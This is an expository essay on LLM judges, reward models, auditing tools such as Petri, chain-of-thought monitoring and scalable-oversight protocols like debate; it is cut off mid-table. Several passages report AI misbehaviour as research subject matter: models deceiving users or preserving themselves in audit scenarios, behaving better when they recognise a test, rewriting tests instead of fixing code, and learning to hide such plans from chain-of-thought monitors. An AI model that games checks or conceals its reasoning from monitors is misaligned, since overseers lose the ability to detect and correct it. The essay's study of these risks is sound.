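A leaderboard can detect small differences between models because it averages many crude verdicts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the top four companies within 25 Elo points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by human votes. Under the Elo formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, and roughly 800 votes are enough to distinguish that from an even match. GRPO, by contrast, has to order eight answers using perhaps one score for each. Researchers who study metrics therefore test whether a metric ranks whole systems correctly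 (*system-level* performance) separately from whether it ranks individual outputs correctly (*segment-level* performance). Gehrmann notes that doing well on one doesn't always mean doing well on the other. Averaging can't remove a bias that favours one system on every question, however, and such biases matter more as the systems get closer in quality.

Calibration matters for both measuring and training, but in different ways. Someone measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs the evaluator's estimate of that rate to match the real one. GRPO doesn't need this, but training can still suffer if the evaluator exaggerates some gaps in quality between answers. Gehrmann criticises reward model benchmarks for reporting only how often a model picks the best answer, which can hide such exaggeration.

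Of the requirements, independence depends least on how the evaluator works. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour on each other's public models in early summer 2025. In September 2026, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic planned to go further and embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of employees.

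OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November, setting terms for access and publication that nobody needs to negotiate for a reward model. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of an earlier pledge of employee-level access. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

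### Evaluation beyond scoring

Before a judge can score anything, someone has to decide what to test and put the model in a situation where the behaviour might appear. Language models now do much of this too. With Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, a researcher writes a short description of a scenario. In one example, an AI adviser at a wealth-management firm learns from a file that it will be updated the next day to favour high-risk investments for every client, which would raise the firm's fees.

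A language model called the *auditor* then turns the description into a test. It plays the people in the scenario, makes up tools and documents, and talks to the target model over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. Afterwards a judge scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as self-preservation and deceiving the user. The judge collects quotations from the transcript before summarizing it, because Anthropic found that this made it invent fewer details. Anthropic also found that current models are not very good at inventing test strategies, though they can produce useful variations on a researcher's idea.

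Auditors can fail in ways that have little to do with scoring. Early versions gave up after one refusal, built obviously artificial scenarios, or badgered the target into behaviour that matters only when it arises unprompted. When Anthropic tested whether models would decide for themselves to report wrongdoing, some auditors spoiled the test by asking leading questions about whether the authorities should know. Even if a judge scored the resulting transcript accurately, researchers would still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. This is probably the best evidence that evaluation involves more than building a good judge.

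In a pilot study, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models served as both auditors and judges, giving 25 combinations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Some judges seemed to favour their own model family slightly. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little because many scenarios weren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. It says comparisons between models are still generally informative.

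Anthropic says it has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic suspected that this made some of Sonnet 4.5's results look slightly too good. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, as well as 70 new scenarios.

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does, with its own models as the raters. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the estimate draws on Slack messages and other internal records, and uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

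These ratings are hard to see as reward modelling, because they describe how a company works and there are no competing answers for a training algorithm to reward. Their main weakness is that they are not independent, since Claude models were rating Claude's contribution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods for such measurements.

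But auditing has a close counterpart in training. Reinforcement learning for AI agents needs tasks, tools, simulated surroundings and a grader, and a Petri scenario has all of these. If a developer used the judge's scores as rewards in GRPO, the audit would become a training environment. Language models also already help prepare training material. Whitehouse and colleagues had a model write the deliberately worse answers used to train J1. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 suggest that AI agents help clean up training datasets, alongside manual review.

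Even so, a good test can make a poor training environment. A scenario that leads a model to deceive its user once in 100 attempts would be useful to an auditor. But if GRPO sampled eight attempts at a time, about 92% of the groups would contain no deception, and a reward that depended only on deception would provide no training signal in those groups. A developer would want a scenario in which deception was more common. Training on the scenario would also make it less useful as a test, because the model might learn to behave well there and still deceive users elsewhere.

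### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's guidelines separate measurement from training in one respect. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see this reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors.

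A policy might write in its chain of thought that it will alter the tests in a coding task instead of fixing the program. A grader that reads the chain of thought could give this a low reward. The policy might then learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, since either change would raise its reward. In the second case, the policy would still cheat, and the developers would have lost their best warning sign.

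Here the distinction between measuring and training affects how developers build their systems. The grader and the monitor could be the same language model with the same prompt, as long as its verdict on the reasoning doesn't reach the training algorithm. Developers who keep the reasoning from the grader will probably catch less cheating in the short run. The guidelines still recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environments, so graders can act on cheating that shows up in what the model does.

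OpenAI wants to preserve *monitorability*, which its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. The researchers found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. This is encouraging, but to show that the separation is responsible, researchers would need to compare these models with ones whose graders had seen the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures monitorability during training and again before deployment. When it released some of its tests, OpenAI said it hoped other developers would report the same measurements.

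Measurement and training are hard to keep separate in practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical review by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several lapses at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. Even hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough, because a policy uses the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answer, so rewarding the answer can change the reasoning.

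### Benchmarks become targets too

The main objection to this view is that developers also use benchmark scores to choose models. They train several versions, compare the results, and release or build on the best one, so the benchmark influences which model they keep even though it is never part of a loss function. The same can happen under OpenAI's guidelines, which advise developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block a model from going ahead. If a model fails and the developers adjust its training until it passes, they are indirectly optimising for that measure.

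This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, so the earlier algebra applies. If quality and error vary equally among ten candidates, the highest-scoring one will be about 2.2 points above average, and half of that lead will be error. Choosing from a hundred candidates raises the lead to about 3.5 points. Each candidate requires at least part of a training run, which limits how much pressure a single developer can put on a benchmark this way. The difference between this and reinforcement learning is large, but it is one of degree. Reinforcement learning can use hundreds of thousands of scores in one run, and it changes what the policy produces instead of picking from a fixed set.

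Gehrmann seems to accept the objection, since he says that arguments like Goodhart's law also apply to leaderboards. Stanford HAI reports that models now get near-top scores within months on evaluations designed to stay difficult for years. Some of this is surely real progress, but the scores alone don't show how much comes from developers aiming at the tests.

The objection shows that an evaluator can lose its independence even if nobody trains on it. The loss is gradual, and applies only with respect to models that people have optimised or selected with the evaluator. Developers can slow it by keeping tests private, letting outsiders run them and replacing them regularly. Gehrmann thinks evaluation researchers should be as willing as people in reward modelling to replace old models with better ones. People who run a leaderboard would then need to keep earlier models' answers so that they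 could rescore them with each new judge.

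## The view that both belong to scalable oversight

Developers use evaluators because people can't read everything that language models write, and can't reliably judge all of what they do read. On this view, LLM judges and reward models are two ways of coping with those limits. A leaderboard judge applies an approximation of human judgement to thousands of answers that nobody will read, and a reward model does the same for the answers a policy generates during training. If scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when direct human review falls short, both seem to belong to it, and it matters little whether their scores are reported in a table or used to update a policy's parameters. People who hold this view can still accept that measuring and training place different demands on an evaluator, because their claim is about purpose.

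Human review is in short supply. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed code that ChatGPT had written, and the median review took about 50 minutes. At that pace, a training run with 31,000 prompts and eight answers to each would need about 207,000 hours of review, or roughly a year's work for a hundred people. The contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, also caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar programming libraries, and then to bugs that were hard to find. Paying for more hours would have helped with some of these misses but not all.

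### From an oversight budget to stronger models

Later papers trace the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses an office-cleaning robot to illustrate the problem. Ideally the user would spend a few hours inspecting each job before rewarding the robot, but training needs far too many rewards for that. With a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, the robot could earn its reward by hiding the mess under the rug.

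The paper mainly proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its true reward on only a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. One approach is to train a model to predict reward from the attempts where it is seen, then use the predictions for the rest. This predictor is a reward model, so in 2016 reward modelling was one of several techniques for scalable oversight. The others included asking users for general rules instead of individual ratings, and having a top-level agent delegate work to sub-agents and reward them.

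Two years later, Leike and colleagues shifted the emphasis from how many hours evaluation takes to how difficult it is. They were interested in work that people can't evaluate unaided, either because it is too technical, like machine code, or because its effects appear late, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. The three forms of supervision fit the view well. A judge that marks the better answer in a pair produces a label, a scalar reward model produces a reward signal, and a judge that explains its verdict produces a critique. Staying effective after models reach that level is much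 harder, and most of the disagreement is about whether an evaluator has to do so to count as scalable oversight.

Bowman and colleagues also wanted a way to study the problem before superhuman models existed. They adopted Ajeya Cotra's proposal of *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Sandwiching is a form of meta-evaluation, but it tests a whole procedure, including the people in it, instead of a single evaluator.

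### Where the evaluator sits

In Leike and colleagues' *recursive reward modelling*, a user first trains an agent on a fairly simple task by ordinary reward modelling. The user then trains a second agent on a harder task, with the first agent helping to evaluate its work, and a third with help from the second. If the final task is to write a fantasy novel, the user would otherwise have to read a whole novel to give one rating. Instead, earlier agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user rates the novel from their reports. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They also warn that if the reports leave out some aspect of the novel, the next agent might take that aspect in any direction.

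*Iterated amplification* works without scoring anything, at least in the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested. It repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
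4. The model trains to give that answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can do alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person uses it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place, and the tasks were puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Learning to split the questions took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the tasks from correct answers took tens of millions.

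Christiano and colleagues suspected that many real applications would instead learn a reward function from the assisted person and train the model to maximise it, which would reintroduce an evaluator. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a combination in which the model imitates the assisted person, who also occasionally inspects the model. The imitation-only version shows that scalable oversight contains more than evaluators, but this does not contradict the view, which only places evaluators inside scalable oversight.

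*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate*, a method that trains two models to win arguments against each other. Both models answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

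Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater claims there are 80,000 primes below a million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. The debater has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If the two figures add up to 80,000, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters keep halving the disputed range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test that number.

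A comparison in logical notation shows what the second debater adds:

$$\exists x.\, H(q,x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists x\, \forall y.\, H(q,x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $x$ is an answer, $y$ is a reply to it, and $H$ is the judge's yes or no. The left expression describes training against a judge or reward model that reads one answer at a time. The policy succeeds if it finds any answer that the judge accepts, including a wrong one. The right expression describes a short debate, in which the policy needs an answer that the judge still accepts after the best possible reply.

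Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model could be less capable than the debaters. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use a debater's opening answer. *Market-making*, a variant of debate, has a single debater that looks for arguments that would most change the judge's mind.

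*Consultancy* also has one model and a weaker judge. Researchers usually assign the model an answer to defend, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the model before deciding whether to believe it. In *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to Roger (2024), who described a training method in which the model's reward is the probability the judge gives that its answer is correct. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses the same arrangement without training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

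*Trained critics* help people find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on critiques that people had written of short summaries. One critique of a summary that described a story as set in a medieval kingdom was that it should mention that the setting was a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. Saunders and colleagues also trained the same models to predict whether an answer had any flaws, and rescaled the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a "critiqueability" score, much as Mahan and colleagues later did with their judge's labels. The critic therefore included what would later be called an LLM judge.

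McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT uses even more of the same methods. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described the bugs. They then ranked several critiques of the code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and trained the critic against it. When CriticGPT reviews new code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage it highlights, and keeps the critique with the highest total. Raising the bonus makes the critiques more thorough, but they also include more bugs that don't exist. For some comparisons between versions of the critic, the researchers used GPT-4 instead of human raters.

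A single oversight project thus used a reward model to train the critic, best-of-n selection to improve the critic's output and an LLM judge to measure it. This is probably the best practical evidence for the view. CriticGPT's eventual purpose was to improve the training of other models, but it is less clear that it would do so. Testing whether catching more bugs leads to better policies was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that it does. They acknowledged that critics might introduce new biases into the human ratings.

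In *weak-to-strong training*, a weaker model's labels train a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels as well. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

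$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the recovered share is one half. One of the tasks was reward modelling, so both models were evaluators in that task. Burns and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their work from scalable oversight, which they describe as improving human supervision. They wanted to know how well a model could do when the supervision stayed poor.

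| Protocol | Who or what evaluates | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | A person, with help from earlier agents | Training signal |
| Iterated amplification | Nobody in the tested version; the model imitates an assisted person | Training signal |
| Debate | A person, or a model that predicts human verdicts | Both; the verdict on an answer is also the debaters' reward |
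| Consultancy | A weaker judge who questions one model | Verdict; also a reward in Roger's version |
| Trained critics | A person who reads the critiques | Verdict, which can become training data |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model that labels examples | Training signal |

Measurement and training are hard to tell apart in several of these protocols. In debate, the judge's verdict both settles the question and is used to train the debaters, so debate would fall under both evaluation and reward modelling if all grading were sorted into those two categories.

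### Two meanings of "scalable"

In 2016, "scalable" mostly meant requiring little human time. Since then it has also come to mean that supervision stays reliable when the overseer is weaker than the model. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses both meanings. It recommends semi-supervised learning as a first step because this method needs less human feedback. It then argues that for artificial general intelligence the issue becomes safety rather than human effort, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them.

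Leike and colleagues set two separate requirements for alignment methods. The methods had to be "scalable", so they would keep working for agents with superhuman abilities, and "economical", so nobody would save money by building an unaligned agent instead. Other work combines these concerns under scalable oversight. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, gives both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of AI behaviour as reasons for scalable oversight. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it in terms of limited resources and bandwidth, but distinguishes two kinds of human error. It classes mistakes from a lack of time, attention or care as tractable. It classes errors as fundamental when they arise on tasks that people judge poorly even with perfect information and plenty of time.

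A method can be scalable in one sense and not the other. Experts who spent a week refereeing a debate about one difficult question might reach a reliable verdict, but they wouldn't save any labour. A strong model that grades weaker ones is scalable only in the labour-saving sense. When GPT-4 compared LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, it replaced human raters at a fraction of the cost, but people could have checked its work. Anyone who knew how bond prices affect interest rates could have spotted the mistake it missed.

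Ordinary judge research is manageable because people can check the judge's verdicts. Zheng and colleagues could meaningfully report that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time because people could judge the same answers sensibly. If the answers are too difficult for the people who label them, high agreement might only mean that the judge and the people miss the same errors. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that oversight methods are hard to verify because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that need them. It also asks what a human overseer should do when a system trained with these methods appears to be misbehaving, since the system might be wrong or the overseer might have misunderstood it.

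Whether a judge is weaker than the model it grades depends on both of them. GPT-4 was stronger than the 13-billion-parameter chatbots it graded in 2023, but the same version with the same prompt would be weaker than a frontier model from 2026. A policy could also overtake its reward model during training. A list of techniques therefore can't show which judges face the harder oversight problem.

If scalable oversight means evaluation that is cheaper than using people, the view is right about nearly every LLM judge and reward model. On the stricter meaning, it is right only about evaluators that judge models more capable than themselves. Its supporters can reply that these cases will become more common as models improve, and that today's judges are practice for them. That seems reasonable, but good performance on answers that people can check doesn't show how a judge will perform on answers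 they can't.

### Who sets the incentives

The main argument against the view is that scalable oversight researchers design a whole procedure, including the incentives of the model being judged, whereas judge research usually holds that model's outputs fixed. On JudgeBench or RewardBench, researchers can improve an evaluator's score by changing its prompt or training, but the answers it judges stay the same. Debate can produce better answers with the same judge, because it gives an opponent a reason to expose mistakes.

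*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states this as a game. A verifier $V$ reads a claim $x$ and the arguments $a$ and $b$ of two players. The first player wants the verifier to accept the claim and the second wants it to reject the claim, so their expected payoffs are

$$\mathbb{P}[V(x,a,b)=1] \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\mathbb{P}[V(x,a,b)=1]$$

If the protocol is sound, the player on the side of the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, even with limited computing time. The paper justifies training models by having them play against each other on this basis. Static accuracy does not provide this assurance, because it does not measure what happens when a model learns which arguments win.

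Training is central to much scalable oversight research. Bowman and colleagues say that prompting models to debate only approximates the debate protocol, which needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the aim of scalable oversight as accurate training supervision for tasks too complex for people to verify.

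The contrast is less sharp in practice because some oversight researchers also leave the judged models untrained. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* relied on prompts to make models act as debaters and consultants. An experiment like this can show how a weak judge responds to an argument, but not what the debaters would learn to say if they were trained to win. In that respect it is similar to ordinary judge research, though its prompts are more elaborate.

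The standard of proof also differs. Zhang and colleagues note that people assess model-based checkers, including LLM judges, by average performance, which can hide systematic failures that a model could exploit. In their protocol, a person reviews a claim through a series of small checks, accepts it once enough have passed, and rejects it if any fails. Suppose an LLM claims that a conference schedule with 50 requirements contains no conflicts. If at least one requirement is broken, checking one at random has at least a 2% chance of finding the problem, whatever the LLM argues. That chance is small, but repeated checks increase it. Zhang and colleagues would let an LLM judge do the checking only if someone could establish a similar limit on how often it passes false claims.

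These arguments separate leaderboard judging from scalable oversight fairly well. They separate reward modelling from it less well, because every reward creates an incentive, and people who train reward models often have to respond to what the policy learns. Leike and colleagues, for example, recommend updating the reward model while the agent trains. Ordinary reward modelling has no second model with an incentive to expose the policy's mistakes, as debate does, but recursive reward modelling can add one by training an agent to criticise another's work.

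### How reviews and textbooks file LLM judges

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* reverses this view by making evaluation the larger category and scalable oversight its hardest part. It defines scalable oversight as a set of evaluation methods that remain effective beyond human level, and discusses it among the difficulties of evaluating language models, along with the biases of LLMs that evaluate other LLMs. *AI Alignment* gives scalable oversight its own section, apart from reward modelling, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats it as one of the difficulties of getting good human feedback.

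Lambert's textbook covers LLM-as-a-judge in its chapter on reward modelling, models built specifically for judging in its chapter on synthetic data, and evaluation in a separate chapter. Its table of contents has no heading for scalable oversight. Zhang and colleagues review scalable oversight together with debate and consultancy, and put LLM judges under model-based verification, next to programs that rank solutions to mathematics problems.

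Some of this disagreement only reflects what each work is about. A textbook on training naturally treats judges as a source of rewards, and a review of evaluation treats them as measuring instruments. But the term "scalable oversight" is also so broad that almost anything can be filed under it. *Safetywashing* (2024) collects arguments for and against working on scalable oversight and labels them all dubious. One argument in favour is that scalable oversight is necessary by definition, because superhuman systems will need some form of supervision. An argument against is that "how do we get superhuman AIs to do what we want" is too broad a question to define an area of safety research. Even if both arguments are weak, they show that we may learn very little about judges and reward models by classing them as scalable oversight, because the term could cover every way of getting better feedback.

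McAleese and colleagues define scalable oversight more narrowly, as improving a human judge's ability to assess a model's answers correctly. Bowman and colleagues' definition doesn't require a person to make the final judgement, so an automated judge could qualify if it stayed reliable. Under the narrower definition, a language model counts as part of scalable oversight if it writes critiques for a human rater, but not if it replaces the rater.

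## Whether an accurate judge is also a good reward

If evaluators with high accuracy on a fixed test set also trained good policies, the same research could serve both measurement and training, and their different purposes would matter much less.

A judge can rank systems accurately and still be a weak reward. Suppose one system answers every prompt better than another, and a judge comparing their answers is right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. Over 1,000 prompts, the better system can expect 600 wins, with a standard error of about 15. It would have to fall more than six standard errors short to lose, so the judge will almost certainly rank the systems correctly. But when the same judge chooses between two answers to a single prompt, it will pick the worse one 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the gaps in quality are all the same size, the judge delivers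 only a fifth of the improvement over choosing at random that a perfect judge would.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can be useless for training. Suppose it only labels answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and all eight answers in a GRPO group are acceptable. Their scores are tied, so the policy learns nothing from them, even if one answer is much better than the rest. Partial ties lose information too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group in which six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The advantages are +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the answer that scored 0.6 and −2.56 for the one that scored 0. Training pushes the policy away from the worst answer but treats the six as equally good.

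### Agreement between prompts and within them

A judge can agree with trusted labels because it knows which prompts tend to get good answers, or because it knows which answer to a given prompt is best. Suppose it scores two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one:

| Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
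| Hard prompt, answer A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard prompt, answer B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.95, because both are high for the easy prompt and low for the hard one. But the judge scores the worse answer higher on each prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is −1. Best-of-n selection with this judge would do worse than choosing at random, and GRPO would train the policy toward the worse answers.

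To separate the two kinds of agreement, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, splits every score into an average for the prompt and a deviation for the answer:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

$S_{x,i}$ is the judge's score for answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and $O_{x,i}$ is the reference label. Their overall correlation depends on both the average for each prompt and the deviations from that average, but a choice among answers to one prompt depends only on the deviations.

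Landesberg had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four Llama-model answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 overall and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. These figures imply that about 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts have higher-scoring answers, which doesn't help choose between answers to a given prompt.

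The cost of this shows up in *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar{O}_{\text{judge}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{O}_{\text{best}} - \bar{O}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each term is the average label of the answers chosen by that method. GPT-5 recovered 21%, about as much as the judge that is right 60% of the time. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

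Ties caused much of the loss in recovery. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available scores and gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg showed it both answers and asked which was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs and recovery rose from 21% to 61%, so GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many answers that it had scored the same. This was an easier test, though, with only two answers to choose from and 500 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer. In a smaller test that compared each of four answers with every other, recovery was lower with pairwise judging than with separate scores, at 12% versus 26% for GPT-4.1 mini over 100 prompts and 69% versus 80% for GPT-5 over 40 prompts.

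Separate scoring by GPT-5 recovered 21% in one test and 80% in another, so these figures seem to depend heavily on the set-up. They also depend on the dataset's labels, which Landesberg took as given. If the labels rank similar answers badly, a good judge will appear to perform poorly within prompts. Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are either right or wrong. The gap was smaller on 512 such problems, with a correlation of 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, but recovery was still only 30%.

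Overall agreement can still be a good way to choose a judge. Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

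The overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. Someone who picked a judge by the overall correlation would have picked the right one and been wrong only about how much it could help. Five judges are too few to establish whether the overall correlation is a reliable way to choose. It can also rise while recovery hardly changes, as it did by about 23% on average when Landesberg rescaled the judges' scores to fit the labels better without reordering them.

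### Finer scores and better policies

Landesberg studied selection and did not train any policies. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, using judges' scores as rewards, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. They compared judges that mark each criterion true or false with judges that rate each criterion from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 ratings can separate answers that would tie under true/false marking. They made 16 comparisons across two small policies, two judges and four test sets, and used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade the trained policies.

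Ratings produced the better average score in 10 of the 16. That alone is weak evidence, since 16 tosses of a fair coin give at least ten heads about 23% of the time. Most of the differences are also small next to the variation between repeated runs. Only in these five does the gap exceed the two standard deviations added together:

| Policy | Judge | Test set | True/false | 0–10 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
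| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Science | 0.302 ± 0.003 | 0.333 ± 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | RaR-Science | 0.334 ± 0.006 | 0.349 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Science | 0.516 ± 0.005 | 0.505 ± 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | HealthBench | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.269 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | ResearchQA | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.589 ± 0.014 |

Five of the 16 differences exceed the noise by this rough standard, and four of those favour ratings. The other 11 are within the noise, including six that favour ratings.

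Ratings did best with the more capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B, winning seven of eight comparisons. Yet that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, so these results don't clearly show that a less accurate reward trained a better policy. A true/false verdict is marked right or wrong against the majority vote of three stronger models, while a rating gets partial credit for how close it comes to their average rating. A judge's accuracy could therefore fall when it switches to ratings even if its judgement is no worse.

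Ties probably explain only part of the benefit. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs in a group tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups tied completely. Complete ties became much more common when the smaller judge assessed all the criteria in one call. In one such case, the share of completely tied groups, which provide no signal, rose from 3% to 34%, and the policy's scores fell slightly, from 0.558 to 0.547 on ResearchQA and from 0.516 to 0.494 on RaR-Science.

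Assessing the criteria together also made judges less accurate in seven of eight settings, so accuracy and training results mostly fell together here. Judges that gave a verdict before explaining it were the most accurate in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Accuracy and usefulness aligned more often than not in these experiments, although Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that they don't always align.

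### The most accurate judge and the worst policy

The mismatch is much starker in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted cheap rubric judges, and their best ones were *probes*. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here on GPT-4o's verdicts, that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. It uses the internal activations of a language model that reads the question, the answer and one criterion but generates no text.

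Xie and colleagues trained the same policy with GRPO, using rewards from probes of four sizes and from an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its verdicts. They measured static accuracy by macro-F1, which balances false positives against missed cases and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-4o graded the trained policies.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy |
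|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
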